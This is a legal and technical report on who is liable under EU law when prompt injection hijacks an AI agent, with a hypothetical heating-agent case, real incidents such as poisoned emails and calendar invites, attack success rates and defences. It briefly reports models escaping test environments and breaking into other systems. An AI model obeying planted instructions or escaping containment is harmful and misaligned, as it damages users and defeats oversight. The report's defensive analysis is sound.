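# Who is liable under EU law when a manipulated AI agent executes harmful commands

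## How a manipulated agent causes harm and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as email, payment services or device controls. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applications and look after buildings. Because an agent acts on what it reads, a stranger can sometimes control it by giving it the right text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The instructions are in natural language and are often hidden in an email, a web page or a file. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the agent and only plants text for it to find.

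A manipulated agent may delete data, move money or switch equipment off. The attacker is the obvious culprit, but often cannot be found or has no money. That leaves the companies behind the agent: the model provider, which makes the AI model; the integrator, which builds the agent on that model and supplies it; and the deployer, which uses the agent in its own activity. Three EU laws adopted in 2024 affect how these companies share responsibility: the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) and the AI Act.

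### Why an agent takes text for orders

The AI Act doesn't define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system. In their account, an agent differs from other AI systems in that it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool use as the critical feature. If a chatbot gets a bank balance wrong, the customer can check the answer, but an agent with access to the account can make a payment based on the same error. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, add that such an action may be hard to reverse and that the agent may repeat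 it before anyone notices. They define an agent partly by the condition that humans check on it far less often than it acts.

The agent consists of a language model that does the planning and ordinary software around it. One part of that software gathers emails, files and user requests, another stores what happened earlier, and a tool executor passes the model's requests to outside systems. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model, but how much damage follows depends mostly on the surrounding software.

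In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the weakness to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by writing the query so that the database always treats anything in the field as data. David C argues that this fix can't be applied to language models. A model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and that text includes the integrator's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email in a single stream. Developers can mark some passages as untrusted, or train the model to give them less weight, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create a boundary that holds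 every time.

David C, writing in December 2025, therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone can trick into using powers they lack themselves. He thinks it quite possible that this vulnerability will never be fully fixed. He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly, and avoiding language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In September 2026, Syed and colleagues still described the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text as a basic weakness of current models.

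If every available model can be tricked, the fact that one was tricked is weak evidence that a company did something wrong. What the agent could access, and who decided to give it that access, matter more for liability.

### The tenant's heating

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a property manager gives its tenants an agent that handles heating, files and rent. A small integrator in the EU built the agent on a model from a US company. The agent also reads the manager's incoming mail, because repair quotes arrive there. One winter day, a forged repair quote arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It switches off the heating in one tenant's flat, and the pipes freeze and burst. The agent also pays €3,000 of the tenant's money to an account that a fraudster controls, sends copies of the tenant's identity papers to an outside address, and deletes a file store that holds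 the tenant's private photos and the manager's business records.

The losses are:

- €9,000 for the tenant's furniture, ruined by water
- €600 to restore the tenant's private photos
- €3,000 of the tenant's money, paid to the fraudster
- the tenant's leaked identity papers, which have no obvious price
- €20,000 to rebuild the manager's business records

The harm totals €32,600 plus the leak. The tenant bears €12,600, and the manager, one of the companies behind the agent, bears the rest.

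Only the attacker controls the first step, which is writing the quote, hiding the instructions and sending the message. The manager could refuse mail from strangers only in theory, because a property manager has to accept quotes from tradespeople it has never dealt with.

Then the agent opens the message. The integrator designed the agent to read incoming mail without a person screening it first. The manager chose to connect this mailbox, the heating, the file store and the rent payments to the same agent. The integrator's software now gives the model its standing instructions, the current task and the whole quote, including the part that no human reader would see.

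This text goes to the model provider's servers, and the model returns a request to use a tool, here to turn off the heating in one flat. Only the model provider can retrain the model to respond differently, but the integrator can choose another model or add its own filters. The model provider may not know that the system controls a boiler.

The model's request is only text and has no effect in the flat until the integrator's tool executor passes it to the heating system. The executor is the last point at which conventional code could stop the request, for example with a rule against switching the heating off in frost or a requirement that a person confirm. The integrator decides whether the product has such a check. The manager decides how broad the agent's permissions are and, if the product offers the choice, whether to leave the check on. If nothing stops the request, the heating system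 receives a command with valid credentials and carries it out. The payment service and the file store treat the commands they receive in the same way.

The tenant, who loses the furniture, controls none of these steps.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Each element of the tenant's case has a counterpart in a documented case. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attack can arrive through an ordinary inbox. An outsider's email could go unnoticed until an employee asked Copilot a business question. Copilot would then retrieve the email along with the company's own material and follow the instructions in it. The data an attacker could reach included financial data. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May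 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. No customers were affected, so there was nobody to compensate. The repair is still informative because only Microsoft, as the supplier, could correct the flaw. An organisation using Copilot could only have disconnected the tool or narrowed its access.

The physical effects in the tenant's case resemble those that three Israeli researchers, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, demonstrated in August 2025. They planted instructions in a calendar invitation and asked Google's Gemini to summarise the week. Gemini then turned off the lights, raised the shutters and switched on the boiler in a Tel Aviv flat. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes this as one of 14 attacks, and the researchers believe it was the first hack of a generative AI system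 with physical consequences. Google objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who may add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of the attacks also worked through an email subject or a document title. The researchers had told Google about the attacks in February. By August, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025), Google's fixes included classifiers that look for injected prompts and a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions such as controlling devices. Because this was a controlled test, again no one had a loss to claim for.

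Google's Andy Wen told Wired at the time that real-world prompt injections were "exceedingly rare". Evidence since then points to growing interest among attackers, but there is less evidence on how often they succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security firm Forcepoint have both documented web pages with hidden instructions for agents. Google drew on a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month. The security firm Zscaler found sites whose hidden text is meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The security company Blue41 tested the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch online bank, and says a two-cent transfer with a crafted description could turn the assistant into a channel for phishing. Vissers and Van hamme (2026),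 in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, present this as a vulnerability they found and helped to close, not as an attack on customers.

In May 2026, an attacker used a public post on X to manipulate Grok, xAI's AI model, and through it Bankrbot, another company's agent that trades cryptocurrency on request. The attacker took 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Responsibility for the loss is hard to assign. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that uses its service, including Grok's. According to a post quoted in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, not the staff of Bankr or xAI. AMBCrypto puts the loss at about $170,000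 and cites reports that 80% to 88% of it was returned after public pressure, which would leave about $20,000 to $34,000 missing. No official statement had confirmed the recovery. If the reports are right, the attacker returned the money and no company paid anything.

It is debatable how to classify the case with the most victims. In spring 2026, people discovered they could talk Instagram's AI support assistant into helping them take over other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The intruders may have been able to access private messages, dates of birth and contact details.

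Meta wrote in its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), that the AI tool "worked properly". It blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. Meta disabled the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users pass a security check. The measures in the letter include no payment, and the Maine record shows that Meta offered no identity-theft protection.

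Both descriptions of the Instagram case can be true. The assistant complied with a request it should have refused, and the code behind it lacked the check that would have prevented the harm. Because Meta ran both the assistant and the account system, the distinction between these failures hardly affects who was responsible. It would matter a great deal in the tenant's case. The US model provider would argue that its model is no worse than any other and that the integrator's code should have blocked the command, while the integrator would blame the model because it followed a stranger's command.

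### Harm without a manipulator

Agents also do damage when nobody has tricked them. In an example from Syed and colleagues, an agent told to tidy up may delete files still in use because their names contain the word "old". Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, recounts a March 2026 report that an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorised to see it. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, although no human had told them to. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found that nobody was quite sure who is liable in such cases.

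When an agent causes harm without a prompt injection, the companies can't use an important legal argument available to each of them in the tenant's case, that an attacker caused the harm. The explanation has to come from the agent's training, design or use. This difference doesn't help the injured person, who may not know at first whether there was an attack. The agent's logs may be the only way to find out, if the integrator or the deployer kept them.

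### A fine does not pay for the furniture

Two kinds of legal consequence can follow when the tenant's pipes burst, and it is easy to run them together.

A regulatory duty is one that a company owes to the public at large, such as a duty to design software securely. If the company breaches it, the supervising public authority can order the company to correct the product, take the product off the market or impose a fine, even if nobody has been harmed. The fine reflects the seriousness of the breach and often the company's turnover. It goes to the public purse, so fining the integrator over this agent would not compensate the tenant for the wet sofa.

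A civil claim for compensation has to be brought by the person who suffered the loss, here the tenant, and it goes to court if the company won't settle. The tenant has to show a kind of loss that the law covers, a legal ground for holding this defendant responsible, and a causal link between the two. The compensation is based on the size of the loss and goes to the tenant. For many claims the legal ground is the defendant's carelessness, but under strict liability the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness.

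A company may break a security rule without hurting anyone, or comply with every rule and still owe compensation. But proof that a company breached a safety rule can make a civil claim against it much easier to win.

### The three laws and their names for the companies

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must build a product securely, handle vulnerabilities while they support the product, and report serious security incidents. National authorities enforce the CRA with orders and fines.

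The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. Companies that make general-purpose AI models have duties, and those who supply or use high-risk systems have stricter ones. High-risk systems are AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Authorities enforce this Act too, including through fines.

The PLD, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is the only one of the three that gives the tenant a claim to compensation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm that defective products, including software, cause to natural persons. The CRA and the AI Act apply directly, but the PLD takes effect through national legislation, so the tenant would sue under the law of a member state.

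Each law has its own vocabulary, and the same company changes its name from one to the next.

| Company | CRA | PLD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the US company) | "Manufacturer" only if it markets the model as a product in its own right; otherwise a supplier to the manufacturer | "Manufacturer" of a component | "Provider" of a general-purpose AI model |
| Integrator (the small EU company) | "Manufacturer" | "Manufacturer" | "Provider" of the AI system |
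| Deployer (the property manager) | No role as a mere user; possibly "distributor" if it supplies the agent to others | No role as a mere user; possibly "distributor" if it supplies the agent to others | "Deployer" |

In the AI Act, "provider" can mean the US company or the integrator. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent built on another company's model is two regulated objects, a model and a system, each with its own responsible company. These roles can also change. A property manager that put its own brand on the agent could take on the integrator's role.

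The laws also start to apply at different times.

| Law | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| CRA | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| PLD | Liability for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for the uses the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
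| CRA | All remaining duties, including secure design | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for AI in products already under EU safety legislation | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk dates are later than the original AI Act's dates of August 2026 and August 2027. The postponement originated in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

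The tenant's legal position depends a good deal on when the agent was supplied and when the harm occurred. Suppose the integrator first supplies the agent in January 2027 and the pipes burst in February. The PLD covers the product, and the integrator must already report under the CRA. But the CRA's design requirements are still ten months away, and so are the AI Act's high-risk rules, if the agent counts as high-risk at all. Even if the pipes burst at the end of December 2027, the CRA's design requirements might not apply, because they cover a product that was on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Such a change would be unusual for a boiler, but an integrator may replace the model inside its agent or connect a new tool to it several times a year, and each time it must be asked whether the change is a substantial modification.

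## What each party can do to prevent manipulation, and how well it works

Several legal tests in the three laws depend on which precautions were feasible when a company supplied or used an agent. The precautions available to the model provider, the integrator and the deployer differ in cost and in how well researchers have tested them.

### Training and filters at the model provider

Syed and colleagues count the instruction hierarchy among the major defences. It trains a model to give untrusted text less weight, and the user doesn't have to do anything. But a model that gives such text too little weight may also ignore text it should act on, such as a plumber's email asking for the water to be turned off before a repair.

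The provider can also put filters around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses filters it calls probes to inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, before the model acts on it. In some products, a second filter checks the actions the model requests and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker has to get past both. Anthropic describes these as protections in its own products, so an integrator has to find out whether they also cover an agent it builds itself.

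*Beyond guardrails*, a post on the blog of the software company Red Hat, explains that a small filter model misses attacks disguised as puzzles or role-play, which the larger model it protects can decode and follow. A filter as powerful as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Lists of forbidden phrases cost less, but David C is wary of them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

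### Measured success rates

The percentage of attacks stopped means little without knowing the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. Anthropic gives both in the system card (safety report) released with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

One test in the card used 1,804 fixed attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked across many models. The attacks were designed to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or moving money, so they are a fair match for the tenant's case. The chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

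*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, shows that tests using fixed attacks overstate how well an agent resists manipulation. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the text, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five agents. Defences have often failed in this way when tested against attackers who adapt.

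Much of the tenant's harm came from actions that change something, such as turning off a boiler. The models in *BrowseSafe++* differ widely in how well they resist attacks with that kind of goal. Adapted attacks succeeded on 7.90% of such tasks against Sonnet 5, 28.52% against GPT-5.5 and 83.51% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models have successors by now, but the spread suggests that an integrator can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a more resistant model. Model choice can't eliminate the risk, because attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks.

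Anthropic's card also reports tests with attackers that refine their methods. For coding tasks, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same 40. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. With the probes switched on, this fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. When Fable 5.1 used a computer through its graphical interface, a similar attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts.

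| Source | Model and task | Attacker | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks developed on an older Claude model | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, graphical interface | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 scenarios |
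| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, coding | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios | 36 of 40 scenarios |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Sonnet 5, browser | Revises its attacks | 64 | 30.66% of tasks | Not reported |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5, browser | Revises its attacks | 64 | 65.23% of tasks | Not reported |

Anthropic regards the coding test as a stress test, not a forecast. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. These are reasonable objections to treating 38 out of 40 as a real-world rate, but they are weaker for a widely sold agent, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved.

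In the coding test, Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity misuse diverted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An integrator may therefore choose a robust model and get an answer from a weaker one, and only the model provider can change that. This could matter in a dispute about who caused the harm. The diversion was much rarer outside coding, at 10% in the graphical-interface test, so it would probably affect a heating agent less.

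*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figures for the more recent GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. These figures don't show whether it is more or less resistant than Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tests.

Any such figure can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the measured robustness of defending models falls as the attacking model becomes more capable. A rate that an integrator relied on when it first supplied the agent may be too optimistic a year later because attackers have better models.

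### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. At a rate of 1%, the chance in 200 attempts is 87%.

Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, so the attempts don't have to hit the same target. If 1,000 property managers use the integrator's agent and each receives one forged quote, the risk to any one of them is 0.1%, which a manager might sensibly ignore. But the integrator should expect one successful attack among its customers each time attackers do this.

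Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attacks can succeed less often than the formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface. The formula would predict a success rate above 99% after 25 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In some scenarios the attack evidently keeps failing however often it is repeated, while in others it succeeds early. Identical agents, however, tend to fail together. A forged quote that fools one manager's agent will probably fool many others with the same settings, so an integrator may face no claims for months and then many in one week.

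### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises organisations to beware of vendors who say they can "stop" it. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, similarly called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

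Companies that sell the technology have also become fairly open about the limits of these defences. Mick McNeil, head of the agent company Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). An agent vendor has a commercial reason to say this, since it leaves the responsibility with the customer, as the article's title indicates. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities, but its system card still records successful attacks with the safeguards on.

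This agreement helps the model provider but hurts the integrator. An integrator that knows no model is immune to manipulation has less of an excuse for giving one unrestricted access to a boiler. This matters for both the legal test of defect and the defence based on the state of knowledge.

### Limits the integrator can build around the model

The integrator writes the software between the model and the outside world and can therefore set limits that hold even after an attacker has taken over the model. David C wants designers to concentrate on such safeguards, which run as conventional code and don't depend on a language model's judgement.

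The most direct safeguard is a permission check in the tool executor. While the agent works on a repair quote, for instance, the executor could allow it only to read the message and draft a reply. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces such permissions outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated Slack workplace chat and 19% of the time in a banking application. With it, the average success rate across applications was 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive, because it tested only one hand-written attack of that type.

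*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result in a larger experiment. It ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defensive set-ups, using an attacker that adapted after failed attempts. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easier in one respect, because the researchers had planted the secrets it was guarding. Code can also recognise an order to switch off the heating in frost, but it can't as easily recognise a fraudster's account number, which looks like any other.

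An integrator can also keep untrusted text away from the tools. One component reads the forged quote and passes on only a price and a date. Another component, which never sees the wording, decides what to do next. The attacker could still falsify the price but could no longer control the boiler. David C likes a simple version of this idea from a discussion on X, in which a model processing someone's text should have its powers reduced to what that person may do. A stranger who sends in a quote has no right to control the heating in a flat, so an agent shouldn't be able to control it while reading that quote.

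This rule would make the agent less useful. The Record reports that the rule's proposer acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The property manager bought the agent partly so that it could turn a quote into a booked repair without human involvement, and under this rule someone would have to step in.

Confirmation is a compromise in which the agent works alone until it reaches a risky action, then waits for a person to approve it. Google required this for device controls after the calendar attacks. Each request takes only a few seconds, but Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes, as the typical problems of keeping a human in the loop. An integrator can limit the fatigue by requiring confirmation only for rare and serious actions,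 such as paying a new recipient or permanently deleting a file store.

### The deployer's choices and the "rule of 2"

The property manager decides which product to use, which accounts to connect and who oversees the agent. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) offered a simple test for these decisions in its February 2026 guidance on agentic AI.

The "rule of 2" began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and others, including Meta, later adapted it to agents. The law firm Freshfields summarises the three risk factors as processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action. An agent may combine any two of them, but all three only with human oversight. The AEPD illustrates this with an agent that answers email automatically, and spells out what each pair requires:

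- An agent that reads untrusted messages and can see sensitive data must not take any action with effects inside or outside the organisation without human supervision.
- If it can see sensitive data and act on its own, it may only process information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee.
- If it reads untrusted messages and acts on its own, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

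The tenant's agent broke the rule because it read mail from strangers, had access to identity papers and private photos, and moved money without anyone's approval. The manager could have complied by requiring approval for the agent's actions or by removing its access to the personal data.

Disconnecting the data would have prevented the leak and saved the photos, but not necessarily the furniture. An agent that reads strangers' mail and controls the heating but has no access to personal data fits the AEPD's third combination, and it can still let the pipes freeze. The rule comes from cybersecurity and works best against data theft. The AEPD presents it as a minimum and a starting point for analysis, and adds that data protection law requires more, such as limiting the agent to the personal data it needs. It also recommends making certain actions reversible. If deleted files had stayed recoverable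 for a month, the tenant wouldn't have needed €600 to restore the photos, and the manager wouldn't have needed €20,000 to rebuild its records.

Logs are the deployer's other main tool, if the product records enough. David C suggests keeping the model's full inputs and outputs where necessary, along with a record of its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning. If a single message works the first time, the log comes too late to prevent the harm and is mainly useful as evidence. Logging also reduces privacy because, as the AEPD notes, the records contain personal data about users and about the people whose affairs the agent handles.

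### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

The integrator could have prevented the largest of the tenant's losses, €9,000 of furniture, more easily than any other party. A rule in the tool executor against switching off the heating in frost takes little work, protects every customer and barely reduces the agent's usefulness, since hardly anyone wants it off then. The rule would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. Asking for confirmation before paying an unknown account is nearly as easy, but it relies on someone reading the request.

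The manager was better placed to prevent the leak of the identity papers. An agent that handles rent and repairs has legitimate reasons to send documents to outside addresses, so it is hard to write a fixed rule for when to block them. The manager could have kept the identity papers out of the agent's reach, and the only drawback would have been having to fetch them by hand now and then.

Only the model provider can lower the risk for every agent built on its model at once. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the success rate at fifteen attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The card does not include the cost of that improvement. A better model also doesn't limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so it can't replace the integrator's rule about frost.

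The evidence is thin beyond such clear cases. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for defences that work at different layers, so we can't tell from these figures whether money is better spent on training or on permission checks. Tests of permission systems against determined attackers are also recent. *RATION* (2026), which proposes access controls that depend on the risk of each action, describes its test as the first that its authors know of to use adaptive attacks against a system-level defence on a particularly demanding benchmark. The biggest gap is that none of these tests measured how often a person reviewing the request would notice that the €3,000 was going to a stranger, although many of the precautions above depend on such a review by someone at the property manager's office.

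## The Cyber Resilience Act: security duties of whoever sells the agent

The CRA requires the manufacturer to design the product securely. In the tenant's case, the manufacturer would normally be the integrator. But the CRA covers products, so it may not apply to the many agents that run entirely on their supplier's servers.

### When an agent counts as a product

The CRA, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to a "product with digital elements" that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that will foreseeably connect to a device or network. The term means hardware or software together with its "remote data processing solutions". Almost any agent connects to a network, so whether the CRA covers it depends mainly on how users get it.

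The European Commission published guidance on which software counts as a product on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the supervising authorities to look to it. According to the summary of the final text in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, software is a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own side. This includes phone apps and browser extensions, but not a web application that people reach only through a browser, unless the application supports another product's functionality.

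The agent would therefore be a product if the tenants installed it as an app, but probably not if they opened it as a web page, even though it would have the same power over the boiler either way. The exception for websites that support another product would rarely change this. It covers a web page that a thermostat's manufacturer provides for controlling the thermostat, but Recital 12 of the CRA excludes cloud services designed outside that manufacturer's responsibility, such as an independent integrator's agent.

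Recital 12 refers cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, a separate EU law on the security of important services. According to the recital, that directive covers cloud providers only if they are medium-sized or larger. A small integrator with a browser-only agent may therefore have no security duties under either the Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2.

If the agent comes with an installed app, the CRA also covers some of the integrator's servers. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) lists three conditions for remote data processing: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its design. In the tenant's case, the phone app may do little more than display messages. The software that collects the mail, calls the model and executes its requests runs on the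 integrator's servers and meets all three conditions. This is true even if the integrator rents those servers, because the third condition depends on who designed the software or took responsibility for its design, not on who owns the hardware.

The function doesn't have to be a central one. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), in its draft of 3 March, does not limit the test to core functions and gives the support chat in a banking app as an example of processing that a function depends on. This is a broader view than that of DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which in February 2026 described it as arguable that an online chat function for financial queries was only ancillary and therefore not covered.

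### The model behind the agent

In that example, an outside company wrote the chat software and runs it. Because the bank didn't design the chat, the chat isn't part of the bank's product, but the bank has to treat it like a third-party component. It must assess the risks and contain them, for instance by isolating the chat from the core banking features and controlling the data flow between them. The example doesn't involve a language model, but the advice is close to what David C recommends for agents.

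A model that an integrator accesses over the internet is treated the same way as the chat. The US company's service stays outside the CRA, and the integrator has to build a product that remains secure even though it depends on that service. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had asked for an explicit exclusion of general-purpose cloud services. The Commission's approach gives cloud companies much of that exclusion and leaves the manufacturers that use their services to deal with the security risks of relying on them.

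A model provider can't rely on this if it sells its own agent. If it supplies the agent as a desktop application or browser extension, the provider is the manufacturer, and the model behind the agent is remote processing that the provider designed itself. The same model can therefore be subject to the CRA in its maker's desktop agent but not in the tenant's agent.

Customising the model rarely changes the result. Under the March draft, software from an outside company counts as the manufacturer's own only if that company built it solely for the manufacturer and to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns it. A licensed model with slight adjustments doesn't meet that test. If the integrator instead downloads a model and runs it on rented servers, the model becomes a component of the integrator's product.

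| How the company supplies the agent or model | Is it a product under the CRA? | Position of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator's agent, used only in a browser | Usually not | Outside |
| Integrator's installed app, with a model reached over the internet | Yes, including the integrator's own server software | Outside, but the integrator treats it like a component |
| Integrator's installed app, with a downloaded model | Yes | Component of the product |
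| Model provider sells only online access | No | Outside |
| Model provider sells its own installed agent | Yes | Part of the product |

The CRA doesn't apply to open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise, so a volunteer who publishes a tool for connecting agents to email has no manufacturer's duties. An organisation that systematically supports such software for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and can't be fined. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that a company that gives software away to earn money from other services may still count as a manufacturer. That could include a provider that releases a model for free to attract customers to its paid hosting. However, a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not count as software, because the CRA defines software as computer code.

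None of these exemptions protects the integrator. It must exercise due diligence on every open-source component it uses, including free ones, though it doesn't have to make each one comply with the CRA individually. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written.

### What the manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer starts with a written assessment of the cybersecurity risks, which covers the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable uses. For the tenant's agent, the integrator would have to consider that strangers can write to the mailbox, since the agent is meant to read repair quotes. The assessment then determines how the security requirements in Annex I of the CRA apply. Several of them correspond to precautions against prompt injection:

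- The product must come with secure default settings, so confirmation for risky actions should be on when the manager first starts the agent.
- It must protect data and commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised.
- It must keep its attack surface small, for example by not giving the agent tools that the current task doesn't need.
- It must reduce the impact of an incident, which is what a rule against switching the heating off in frost does.
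- It must record relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions.

These requirements leave room for judgement, but the guidance limits it. Under the March draft, a manufacturer can't leave a risk untreated only because treatment is expensive, if the product would then fall short of the requirements. If no measure is adequate, the manufacturer may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the product's purpose. SCHUTZWERK reads the final text the same way and adds that a vague disclaimer can't shift an unsolved design problem to the customer. The integrator sells the agent for reading quotes from tradespeople, so it couldn't satisfy the CRA by telling property managers to connect only trusted mailboxes.

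Due diligence on the model means working out what the product needs from it and checking that the model provides it. The draft suggests asking for technical documentation, running tests where appropriate and writing security guarantees into the contract. It also accepts certificates under general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 as evidence for cloud services. Such a certificate covers how a company manages information security, not how often its model acts on a forged quote. Injection tests like those in Anthropic's system card are more useful, provided the integrator also finds out whether the provider sometimes routes requests to a weaker model. A small integrator can read a system card but has little power to negotiate a contract with a large US company.

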